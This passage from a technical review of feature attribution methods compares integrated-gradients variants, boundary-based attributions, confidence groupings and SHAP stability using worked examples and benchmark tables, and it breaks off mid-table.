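Zhu, Chen and colleagues object that training data usually lie far from the decision boundary. Inputs close to the boundary are therefore likely to be unlike the training data, and the boundary's exact position may depend on chance during training. If so, BIG and Robustness-S would describe the model's behaviour where it is least reliable. The objection resembles the one against masked images, but it applies to inputs that look normal.

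The small size of the change is a partial answer. On the standard ImageNet model, the average distance to the adversarial examples was 0.548. That is about a third of one brightness level per colour value if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard input, whereas a deletion test eventually blacks out the whole photo. But a change too small to see can still form a pattern that never occurs in real photos, so closeness to the original doesn't prove that the input resembles what the model was trained on.

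Whether the nearest decision boundary is a useful test also depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know how an attacker could fool the model needs the boundary as it is, including its accidental features. Someone who wants to know which evidence the model used in an ordinary photo has less reason to care about the boundary.

AttEXplore, the remedy proposed by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, still relies on adversarial changes. At each step of the attack, it averages gradients over 20 randomly altered copies of the image, which favours changes that would also fool other models. Its insertion score on ResNet-50 was 0.420, compared with 0.227 for BIG. Averaging may remove noise, but it may also remove quirks of the particular model that a faithful attribution should include.

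Vlassopoulos and colleagues answer the objection by searching for the boundary among realistic inputs. For a table of data, their method works as follows:

1. Pick the training examples closest to the input that the model assigns to the other class.
2. On the line from the input to each of them, locate the point where the class changes by repeatedly halving the interval. Keep the closest such point.
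3. Generate new points on both sides of the boundary around it and record the model's predictions.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these predictions. Its coefficients approximate the boundary's normal.

For images, they ran the search on the short codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They tested the method on artificial pictures of irises whose class depended on two flat boundaries, defined by properties such as petal length and colour. It recovered the true coefficients of these boundaries with high accuracy from a trained classifier's predictions.

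The drawback is that the method depends on the autoencoder. The classifier receives reconstructions instead of the original images, and if a reconstruction changes the predicted class, the explanation is useless. Vlassopoulos and colleagues adjust the autoencoder's training to make this less common. Their scores also apply to properties that the user has labelled in advance, such as "smiling" or "large petals", so they can't be used directly to confirm or refute a heatmap over pixels.

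## Splitting the path where the output changes from where it is flat

IG gives equal weight to gradients from the part of its path where the output changes quickly and from the saturated part, where it hardly changes. Several research groups argue that the saturated part adds mostly noise, because gradients taken where the output is level can't explain how it reached that level. Attributions that drop this part or give it less weight score better on masking tests. But the argument fails on models small enough to check by hand, so the better scores may have another cause.

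### Split IG

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tracked the "harvester" logit of the image network Inception-v3 as the input changed from a plain grey image to a photo of a harvester. The logit made nearly all of its climb in the first third of the path. Their method, Split IG, cuts the path at the first point where the output has covered a share $\psi$ of its total change, usually 90%:

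$$\alpha^* = \inf\big\{\alpha : F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) > F(x') + \psi\,\big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\big\}$$

Integrating from 0 to $\alpha^*$ gives one attribution, integrating from $\alpha^*$ to 1 gives another, and the two add up to IG. By completeness, the scores from the changing part sum to 90% of the change in output, and those from the saturated part sum to the other 10%.

Miglani and colleagues applied this to the logit of the labelled class for 2,500 ImageNet images on three networks. They compared the vector lengths of the two attributions. They also ranked the pixels by each attribution and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, replacing masked pixels with zero.

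| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cut point $\alpha^*$ | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| Size of saturated part ÷ size of changing part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Area between curves: changing part | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Area between curves: saturated part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Area between curves: whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |

On Inception-v3, the saturated part of the path accounts for a tenth of the change in output, but its attribution is about 2.5 times as large as the changing part's. This is possible because large positive and negative scores can have a small sum. The full IG map therefore resembles the saturated part's map (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the changing part's (0.63).

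Much of the difference in size comes from length. The cut falls at 0.28 on average, which makes the saturated part of the path about 2.6 times as long as the changing part. On Inception-v3, the two therefore contribute roughly equally per unit of path.

Dropping the saturated part raised the area between the curves by 11% to 17%. The saturated part alone still ranked pixels far better than a random ranking, which would average zero, but it was less stable than the changing part. When Miglani and colleagues added slight noise to the images, the saturated part's map on Inception-v3 changed by up to 67% of its size, compared with 53% for the changing part.

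The output can still change after the cut. If a logit climbs to 1.5 and then falls to a final value of 1, Split IG cuts at 0.9 and assigns the rest of the climb and the whole fall to the "saturated" part. Such overshoots could account for some of that part's size. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before interpreting an IG map, which would reveal any overshoot.

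### Integrated Decision Gradients

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), the method of Walker and colleagues, replaces the sharp cut with a continuous weight. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point on the path:

$$\text{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{dF}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

We evaluate both derivatives at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. If the logit grows by 20 per unit of path near the start and by 0.1 per unit later, a gradient near the start counts 200 times as much as a later one.

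Walker and colleagues derive this from a new axiom, which requires a point on the path to contribute to the attribution if and only if $dF/d\alpha \neq 0$ there. IG breaks the axiom because it counts every gradient, and Split IG breaks it because its weights are 1 before the cut and 0 after it.

The decision region can be very short, and 50 evenly spaced steps may sample it only once or twice. IDG therefore chooses its steps adaptively:

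1. Run the model at evenly spaced points along the path and record how much the logit grows in each interval.
2. Distribute the gradient computations among the intervals in proportion to that growth.
3. Multiply each gradient by the local rate of change and average, allowing for the uneven spacing.

In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. Walker and colleagues judged the resulting map equivalent to one made with 600 evenly spaced steps.

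The comparison covered five path methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and adversarial gradient integration (AGI) follows the path of an adversarial attack. The table shows the results for ResNet-101.

| Method | AIC | SIC | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.571 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Split IG, changing part | 0.589 | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.148 |
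| Guided IG | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| AGI | 0.675 | 0.609 | 0.561 | 0.172 |
| IDG | 0.701 | 0.638 | 0.592 | 0.108 |

IDG also came first on all four tests for the other two networks. Walker and colleagues credit the weighting rather than the sampling, but both contributed similar gains in their ResNet-101 comparison. The weighting alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding adaptive sampling raised it to 0.586. Adaptive sampling also raised plain IG to 0.532. Intervals where the logit doesn't grow get few or no samples, so the sampling may also remove part of the saturated region.

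The choice between logits and confidence matters here too. Suppose a two-class model's margin rises steadily from −5 at the baseline to 15 at the input. Its slope is 20 everywhere, so the margin has no decision region and IDG is just 20 times IG. But the confidence changes fastest at $\alpha = 0.25$, where the path crosses the decision boundary, so weighting by its slope would concentrate on the boundary. Walker and colleagues weight by the slope of the logit in their examples, which doesn't necessarily concentrate there.

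### Scores that sum to 5 instead of 1

Take a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the path and then stays at 1. Its slope is 5 during the rise, so

$$\text{IG} = 5 \times 0.2 = 1, \qquad \text{IDG} = 5 \times 5 \times 0.2 = 5$$

The feature changed the output by 1, but IDG gives it a score of 5. In general, IDG's scores sum to the integral of $(dF/d\alpha)^2$, which usually differs from the change in output.

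Walker and colleagues state that IDG satisfies completeness when the output never falls along the path, and they give a proof. They first assume that the output always rises and change the variable of integration from $\alpha$ to the output itself, $\beta$. Because $d\alpha = d\beta / (dF/d\alpha)$, the weight cancels:

$$\text{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_{F(x')}^{F(x)} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta$$

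Walker and colleagues take this to be a path integral of the same form as IG, and therefore complete. But a path integral multiplies each gradient by the distance the feature moves in that step. A feature that moves evenly with $\alpha$ moves unevenly with $\beta$, and the factor that cancelled is the one that accounts for this. In the example, the gradient is 5 throughout the rise and $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, so the formula at the end of the proof also gives 5. The flat stretch doesn't affect this result because they remove such stretches before applying the argument.

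IDG also violates linearity. For $F = x$ the IDG score is 1, but for $F = x/2$ it is 1/4, so halving the output divides the score by four. The score can also have the wrong sign when the output falls. For $F = 1 - x$, the gradient and the weight are both −1, so the feature gets a score of +1 even though it lowers the output by 1.

Walker and colleagues assume that the output never falls along the path, saying that IG's axioms need the same condition and citing *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). But the chain-rule proof of IG's completeness works whether the output rises or falls, and one of the examples in that paper satisfies completeness on a path that doubles back. For $x_1 x_2$, the path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The scores are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, the change in output between the path's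 endpoints.

Other weights have the same problem. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, show that if a function $g(\alpha)$ weights the gradients, the scores fall short of the change in output by

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - g(\alpha)\big)\, \frac{dF}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, $g$ is 5 during the rise and the shortfall is −4, an excess of 4. Their own method gives more weight to points near the input, the opposite of what IDG usually does. They prove that weights rising evenly from 0 to 1 reduce the variance from noisy gradients to a third. But the same weights also halve the scores of a linear model, so the noise becomes about 15% larger relative to the scores.

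Rescaling a whole map doesn't change the order of its pixels, so none of this affects IDG's results on insertion and deletion. It matters when someone reads a score as an amount of output or compares scores across images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* avoids the problem by dividing the actual change in output at each step among the features, giving larger shares to those with larger squared gradients. The shares add up to 1, so the scores add up to the total change. The method's average lead over the next-best method on ranking tests was only 0.44%.

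### A flat output that hides two large effects

The slope of the output along the path is a sum with one term per feature. It can be zero because all the gradients are zero or because positive and negative terms cancel. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example of the first case, a ReLU unit that stays off along the whole path. IG then gives every feature a score of zero.

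In image networks the second kind seems common. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues plotted both quantities for one photo in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. From $\alpha = 0.3$ onwards, the slope was close to zero while the gradients stayed large. They treat the large gradients as noise from pixels that don't contribute to the output. Zhuo and Ge (2024) also describe saturation in *IG²* as a gradient that doesn't point along the path, and conclude that the path isn't moving the important features.

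Features can affect the output even when it is flat along the path. For example, let $F = x_1 - x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output is 0 everywhere on the path. IG gives the features scores of +1 and −1, while IDG gives both a score of 0, as its axiom requires. Resetting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, and resetting $x_2$ raises it by 1, so IG's scores match these effects exactly. If $x_1$ were an applicant's extra debt and $x_2$ their extra income, IDG's scores would wrongly imply that neither affected the predicted risk. Dividing up the change in output at each step doesn't help, because the output doesn't change. Split IG can't choose a cut, because the output never exceeds its starting value.

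A third feature makes the example more like an image. Let

$$F(x) = \min(5x_1, 1) + x_2 - x_3$$

with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The first feature raises the output to 1 over the first fifth of the path, and the other two cancel all the way along.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when the feature alone is reset | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| IG | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
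| Split IG, changing part | 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.9 |
| Split IG, saturated part | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.1 |
| IDG | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

IG again matches the effect of resetting each feature, while IDG and the changing part of Split IG both make the first feature look five times as important as the others. The saturated part's attribution is 1.24 times as large as the changing part's, and its cosine similarity to the full IG map is also higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.78. Miglani and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks and took it as a sign that saturated gradients distort IG, but here it occurs in a model where IG has no error.

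A large attribution from the flat, saturated part of the path may be noise, or it may reflect real evidence for and against the class that cancels out. The masking results suggest that some of it is noise in real networks, because removing the saturated part improved the ranking, but they can't show that all of it is. Measuring how well the saturated part's scores predict the signed effect of masking small regions would help distinguish noise from evidence.

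### The decision region lies in near-black images

Walker and colleagues show a photo for which the gradient at $\alpha = 0.02$ alone gives an excellent-looking map, and another for which IDG mainly amplifies the gradient at $\alpha = 0.005$. With a black baseline, a white pixel has a brightness of about 5 out of 255 at $\alpha = 0.02$ and about 1 at $\alpha = 0.005$, so the interpolated images at both points would look black to a person.

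The logit probably levels off so early because the network recognises the object in a dim photo about as well as in a bright one. If so, the decision region is where the image becomes just bright enough to recognise. The model's output does change there, but only because the object becomes visible, and photos this dark are rare in the training data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues' objection to points near the boundary therefore applies here too. The model may rely on different pixels at full brightness, but IDG gives almost no weight to the part of the path that could show whether it does.

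Reweighting also can't recover a feature whose gradient is zero along the entire path. Zhuo and Ge use the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 3). On the straight path the first term is always larger, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 0, and $x_2$ stays at 0 under any weighting. But $x_2$ does affect the output when $x_1$ alone is reset to 0, because it keeps the output from falling below 2. IG² gives $x_2$ some credit by taking a different path, which starts at the input and moves step by step towards the network's internal representation of an example from another class.

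*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also changes the path, but traces much of the noise to the early steps, which IDG favours. A straight path brings in fine texture at the same rate as the outlines of the object. The proposed method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then adds them in order from dominant structure to fine detail. It is still a path integral, so completeness holds.

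On ImageNet with the small network ResNet-18, this method scored 0.342 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.159 for IG and 0.182 for IG², whose path is meant to escape saturation. On VGG-16, this method scored 0.374, IG 0.240 and IG² 0.305. Avoiding saturation helped on both networks, but bringing in structure before detail helped more. Kim and colleagues caution that an orderly path doesn't by itself make the attribution faithful.

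### SIGMA

Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (SIGMA, 2026), avoid the near-black images by starting from the photo itself. Their method walks from the input towards low confidence, with no baseline to choose:

1. Add a small random pattern to the image, subtract the same pattern, and compare the model's confidence on the two copies.
2. Move the image a little way along the pattern in whichever direction lowers the confidence.
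3. Compute the gradient of the confidence at the new point, and rescale it so that its entries sum to the drop in confidence over that step.
4. Repeat until the confidence falls below 1%, then add up the rescaled gradients. Average the result over seven walks.

Like boundary-based IG, SIGMA compares the input with a nearby image that the model classifies differently, but it continues past the boundary until hardly any confidence is left. The final images look like noisy versions of the original. For one goldfish photo, the model classified the final image as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead, depending on the walk.

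SIGMA's path also has a saturated region, because confidence changes little at first when the input is far from the boundary. For a photo of a ladybug, Henry and colleagues built separate maps from the sensitive and saturated regions and computed the SIC area for each.

| Order in which pixels return | SIC area |
|---|---|
| Gradients from the sensitive region | 0.92 |
| Gradients from the saturated region | 0.69 |
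| Random order | 0.42 |
| Complete SIGMA map | 0.93 |

The sensitive region gave the better ranking, but the saturated region still did much better than random, as in Miglani and colleagues' experiment. Including the saturated region with a small weight did no harm. However, these results come from a single image, and the horizontal axis was the share of pixels revealed instead of the compressed file size that the original SIC uses.

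Across 1,000 ImageNet images, SIGMA had a small lead on ResNet-50, where it scored 0.60 against 0.59 for IG² and 0.53 for IG, and on MobileNetV2, where it scored 0.56 against 0.55 for IG. On a vision transformer, IG scored slightly higher (0.76 against 0.75). On lung CT scans, SIGMA had a better SIC score than IG (0.76 against 0.72), but its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the area marked by radiologists in only 58% of cases, compared with 94% for IG.

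The rescaling in step 3 makes the scores sum to the total drop in confidence, but it would do the same for any map with a nonzero sum, even random numbers. It can also distort the scores. For example, gradients of 3 and −2.9 at two pixels sum to 0.1. To match a drop in confidence of 0.2, SIGMA doubles them to 6 and −5.8, although confidence cannot change by more than 1. If the second gradient were −3.1, the sum would be negative and the rescaling would reverse both signs. A true path integral avoids this by multiplying each pixel's gradient by that pixel's own movement. Averaging several walks may hide the worst cases.

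### The shadow experiment

In a paper published in June 2026, Murphy and Shrestha tested whether IG's scores depend on parts of the path that have little to do with the input. They used a function of two features that is flat except for one local bump. They moved the bump around a circle centred on the origin and recorded the attribution at the point (1, 1). The bump always stayed far from that point, but IG's scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the point. They call this effect a "shadow".

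A bump in the middle of the path changes how IG divides the total between the two features. Completeness still holds because the output at either end stays the same. IDG wasn't part of this experiment, but its formula implies that it would make shadows worse. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of the path and falls back to 0 over the next tenth, so the slopes are 10 and −10. IG's scores sum to 0 because the rise and fall cancel. IDG squares the slopes, so its scores sum to $100 \times 0.2 = 20$. Its adaptive sampling might skip the fall, but the scores would still sum to 10.

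Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the path with a cloud of random images and uses the model's average output over the cloud. For photos, the cloud begins as pure noise around a grey image and narrows around the input. The method integrates the gradients of the average output with respect to the centre and spread of the cloud. Any single bump has less influence because the early clouds cover a wide area. In the experiment, the shadow was weaker but didn't disappear.

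They also measured where on the path each method accumulates its attribution, averaged over 100 images. IDG had a sharp spike at the start, and Reveal-IG accumulated most of its attribution near the end. IG accumulated most of its attribution early, which is hard to reconcile with Miglani and colleagues' finding that the later, saturated part dominates. However, Murphy and Shrestha added up the absolute changes at every step, so every early fluctuation in the gradients adds to the total. Miglani and colleagues summed each part before measuring its size, which partly cancels such fluctuations.

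### Retesting IDG with signed metrics

Murphy and Shrestha also compared IDG with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used insertion minus deletion, with pixels ranked by absolute score or by positive evidence only, and Sensitivity-n, which takes signs into account. Higher values are better on all of these metrics. Blur IG follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one.

| Method | ResNet-50: absolute | ResNet-50: positive only | ResNet-50: Sensitivity-n | ViT: absolute | ViT: positive only | ViT: Sensitivity-n |
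|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| IDG | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.280 | 0.260 | 0.025 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 | 0.377 | 0.495 | 0.081 |

IDG again ranked pixels better than IG, so another group has now replicated Walker and colleagues' main result. The gain was largest when the ranking ignored the signs of the attributions. On Sensitivity-n, the two methods differed by only 0.001 and 0.002, within the margin of error of about 0.004. IDG seems better than IG at finding pixels that matter, but no better at measuring how those pixels affect the output. The small examples suggest the same, because IDG gives less weight to evidence for and against the class wherever the two balance.

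Reveal-IG's large lead on the signed tests depends partly on where its path ends. In the version tested, the path ends at a cloud with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the network's input units, or roughly 14 brightness levels out of 255, rather than at the clean photo. Murphy and Shrestha tried several endpoints on the same images and metrics and found this one best overall. When the path ended at an almost clean photo, Reveal-IG's scores on ResNet-50 fell to 0.104, 0.124 and 0.035. These are still above IG's, but the first is well below IDG's. With every noisier endpoint, Reveal-IG kept a clear lead on the signed tests.

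Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging over noisy copies of the input rather than from separating the steep and flat parts of the path. Yeh and colleagues had already found that such averaging lowers IG's infidelity. Murphy and Shrestha didn't include the obvious control, ordinary IG averaged over copies with the same amount of noise. With ten noisy copies at each of 50 steps, this control would need about as many gradient computations as Reveal-IG. Reveal-IG takes 1.1 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 seconds for plain IG.

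## Grouping test inputs by the model's confidence

Most of the scores so far are averages over a whole test set, which mixes inputs near the decision boundary with inputs far from it. Such an average can't show whether a method's lead holds for both. Researchers can separate the inputs in several ways:

- A probability band uses the confidence alone. For a two-class model, inputs with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 count as near the boundary, and those above 0.9 or below 0.1 as far from it.
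- Grouping by margin compares, say, the third of inputs with the smallest margins with the third with the largest.
- Grouping by distance uses how far an input must move before the prediction flips, which adversarial attacks can estimate.

These groupings often disagree about the same input.

### Why bands and margins disagree

The top confidence band is too coarse because softmax flattens at high confidence. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2, and every larger margin falls into the same band. That band would group the axolotl photo, which has a margin of at least 34, with inputs for which a single mask could change the predicted class.

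With more than two classes, the margin also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In a ten-class model, an input with a confidence of 0.9 has a margin of 2.2 if the remaining 0.1 all goes to one class, and 4.4 if it is split equally among the other nine. An input with a confidence of 0.5 also has a margin of 2.2 if the rest is split equally, so the 0.4 to 0.6 band identifies inputs near the boundary only in two-class models.

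Calibration moves inputs between bands too. Developers often calibrate a classifier by dividing all its logits by a constant. If a two-class prediction has a logit margin of 4, dividing by 2 lowers its confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. This takes the input out of the "certain" band, although the decision boundary hasn't moved. Sorting inputs by margin gives the same order before and after calibration.

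Akhavan Attar and colleagues add that calibration doesn't prevent high confidence on hard or unfamiliar inputs. They recommend using a smoothed maximum of the logits instead. On the CIFAR-100 test set, this value was lower for images whose true class the model ranked lower. It is therefore useful for identifying difficult inputs, but it doesn't measure distance from the boundary. An input whose top two logits are tied at 30 lies exactly on the boundary, yet its smoothed maximum is 30.7, close to the 32.49 of the easy image in their example.

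### Confidence against distance

In the last layer of a network, distance and confidence are closely linked. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, uses the fact that the final logits are linear in the features the earlier layers produce. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weight vectors of the predicted class and a rival, the distance in feature space to the boundary between them is

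$$d = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|W_i - W_j\|}$$

Let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be the smallest and largest values of $\|W_i - W_j\|$ over all pairs of classes. An input at distance $\delta$ from its nearest boundary then leads every rival by at least $\delta\rho$ and leads at least one of them by no more than $\delta\rho'$. With $n$ classes, this limits the confidence $p$ from both sides:

$$\frac{e^{\delta\rho}}{e^{\delta\rho} + n - 1} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta\rho'}}{e^{\delta\rho'} + 1}$$

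Yousefzadeh's example is a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with $\rho = 0.876$ and $\rho' = 0.969$. The average distance to the decision boundaries was 5. The formulas give these limits:

| Distance in feature space | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Because $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are close in this model, ranking inputs by margin gives almost the same order as ranking them by distance in feature space. Neither ranking is a good guide to distance in pixels, because the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features. An input with a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of length 4 is about 0.5 away from a flip, while the earlier example had a margin of 10 but was only 0.2 away because its gradient was much steeper. The adversarial searches on ImageNet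 suggest that such short distances are common, since they flipped most photos with changes averaging a fraction of one brightness level per colour value.

A model can also be highly confident about inputs unlike its training data. In Yousefzadeh's example, the training data spans a region 10.4 across in a feature space 110 across. Inputs far outside that region can be far from every decision boundary, and the formula then guarantees high confidence.

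Grouping by margin suits masking tests, which make large changes in fixed directions, because the margin indicates how much evidence masking must remove before the prediction flips. Measured distance to the decision boundary is better for Robustness-S and infidelity with small perturbations, which depend on the model's behavior near the input. Neither recommendation comes from a published comparison.

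### Repeated SHAP explanations

The most detailed evidence on probability bands concerns how stable attributions are. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP scores change between repeated runs on the same model and input. SHAP fills in absent features from a background sample of training rows, so a new sample can change the scores. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per input with background samples of 100 rows, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare.

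They tested five kinds of model, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. The datasets were German Credit, a census income dataset, a diabetes dataset, and Give Me Some Credit, which asks whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. For each pair of runs, they calculated three distances:

- the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores
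- the Jaccard distance between the two sets of top three features, which is $1 - |A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$ for sets $A$ and $B$
- a distance between the full rankings that gives more weight to the top ranks

Replacing one of the top three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, because the old and new sets share two of their four distinct features. Replacing all three gives a distance of 1.

To judge whether a distance is large, they simulated random disagreement. For rankings, they shuffled a shared order so that each extra swapped pair of features multiplied an order's probability by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5. They used the smallest average distance across these settings as the threshold. For the top three features, this threshold is below 0.5, so exceeding it only means that at least one of the three changed. For Euclidean distance, they simulated random ways of dividing a total score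 of 0.4 among the features.

The table shows the share of run pairs that disagreed for FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows.

| Dataset | Euclidean distance above threshold | Top three changed | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagreed about the most important feature almost half the time, even though the explanations look stable everywhere by Euclidean distance. Increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 helped, and the top three features then changed in 19% of pairs. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

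Hwang and colleagues then compared inputs with certain predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) to inputs with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). They could do this for 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. One of the others lacked stored probabilities, and one had no certain predictions. Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for several model types varied more when predictions were certain.

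Attributions for confident predictions on the other datasets weren't always stable either. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

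### Why the order reverses on one dataset

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from small gaps between scores. Noise of 0.003 can reorder three features that score 0.020, 0.018 and 0.015, even though the Euclidean distance between the runs is tiny, while noise of 0.02 can't reorder features that score 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. They didn't measure the gaps within individual explanations.

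Completeness may explain why the gaps would be small for confident predictions on this dataset. SHAP scores add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction on the background rows. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell behind, so a confident "no" is close to the average prediction and leaves almost nothing to divide among the features. The table gives these totals, assuming a model's average prediction equals the share of positives.

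| Dataset | Share of positives | Total score for a prediction of 0.05 | Total score for a prediction of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.437 | −0.39 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 0.332 | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| German Credit | 0.299 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.067 | −0.02 | 0.43 |

Give Me Some Credit is the only dataset where the confident "no" has a smaller total than the uncertain prediction, and it is also where the order reversed. That the smaller total explains the reversal is an inference. Hwang and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't identify class imbalance as the cause, and large scores can cancel to give a small total. An easy test is to look at predictions of 0.95 on this dataset. They are just as certain as predictions of 0.05 but have a total of about 0.88, so their explanations should be more stable if the inference is right.

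The choice of output may also contribute to the reversal, because Hwang and colleagues explained probabilities, which compress differences between confident predictions. Repeating the study on log-odds would show how much of the reversal comes from softmax.

Stable scores can still be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with 100 cluster centres, the scores hardly varied between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, the figure was 89% with cluster centres and 6% with random rows. The background is part of the definition of a Shapley value, so using cluster centres means computing a slightly different quantity.

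### GPEC: uncertainty from the shape of the boundary

Even a deterministic attribution method can give two similar inputs very different scores if the decision boundary bends sharply near them. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) introduces GPEC, a method for warning users about this. GPEC needs access to the classifier's predictions, a set of examples with their attributions, an estimate of the noise in those attributions, and a sample of points on the decision boundary. For a new input, it outputs a variance for each feature's score.

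GPEC treats the attribution method as an unknown function and fits a Gaussian process to it, a model that predicts a function's value at a new point from its values at similar points. The crucial part is the kernel, which defines "similar". GPEC computes it as follows:

1. Measure the distance $d(m_i, m_j)$ between each pair of sampled boundary points, travelling along the boundary instead of straight across.
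2. Convert each distance into a similarity, $e^{-\lambda d(m_i, m_j)}$.
3. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, average these similarities, giving most weight to the boundary points closest to each input.

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{i,j} w_i(x)\, w_j(x')\, e^{-\lambda d(m_i, m_j)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\rho \|x - m_i\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\rho \|x - m_l\|^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With $\lambda = 1$, two points that are 1 apart on a flat boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary between them winds and the path along it has length 3, their similarity is 0.05. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the kernel's value, but only for sufficiently small $\rho$.

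Lower similarity means that known attributions reveal less about the new one. Suppose the kernel is rescaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, and there is a single explained example $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The variance at a new input is then

$$V(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x, x_1)^2}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

Without noise, the variance is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.91 at a similarity of 0.3. Noise with a variance of 0.5 raises the 0.19 to 0.46.

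This formula doesn't include the attribution scores. If the kernel settings stay fixed and a method has no noise, GPEC therefore gives every feature the same uncertainty, and gives IG the same uncertainty as the plain gradient, even when the neighbouring explanations disagree with each other.

GPEC also doesn't measure distance from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, moving an input straight away from it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. For example, in the linear model $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the inputs (2, 1) and (8, 9) lie on the same perpendicular to the boundary. The kernel treats them as identical, so an explanation of one leaves no uncertainty about the other. This is right for the gradient, which is (3, 4) at both, but IG with a zero baseline gives (6, 4) at the first and (24, 36) at the second, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

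Hill and colleagues first mapped the uncertainty for models with two features. On an artificial boundary that oscillates rapidly between −4 and 4, GPEC's uncertainty was highest in that range. Three methods that measure only estimation noise gave fairly uniform maps. They included BayesSHAP and BayesLIME, which are versions of SHAP and LIME with built-in error estimates.

They then trained models with increasing regularisation, which should simplify the decision boundary. They penalised the number of leaves in the tree models for tabular data and the weights in the networks for images. The table shows how far the average uncertainty fell from the unregularised model to the most regularised one.

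| Dataset | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 26% | 0% | 2% |
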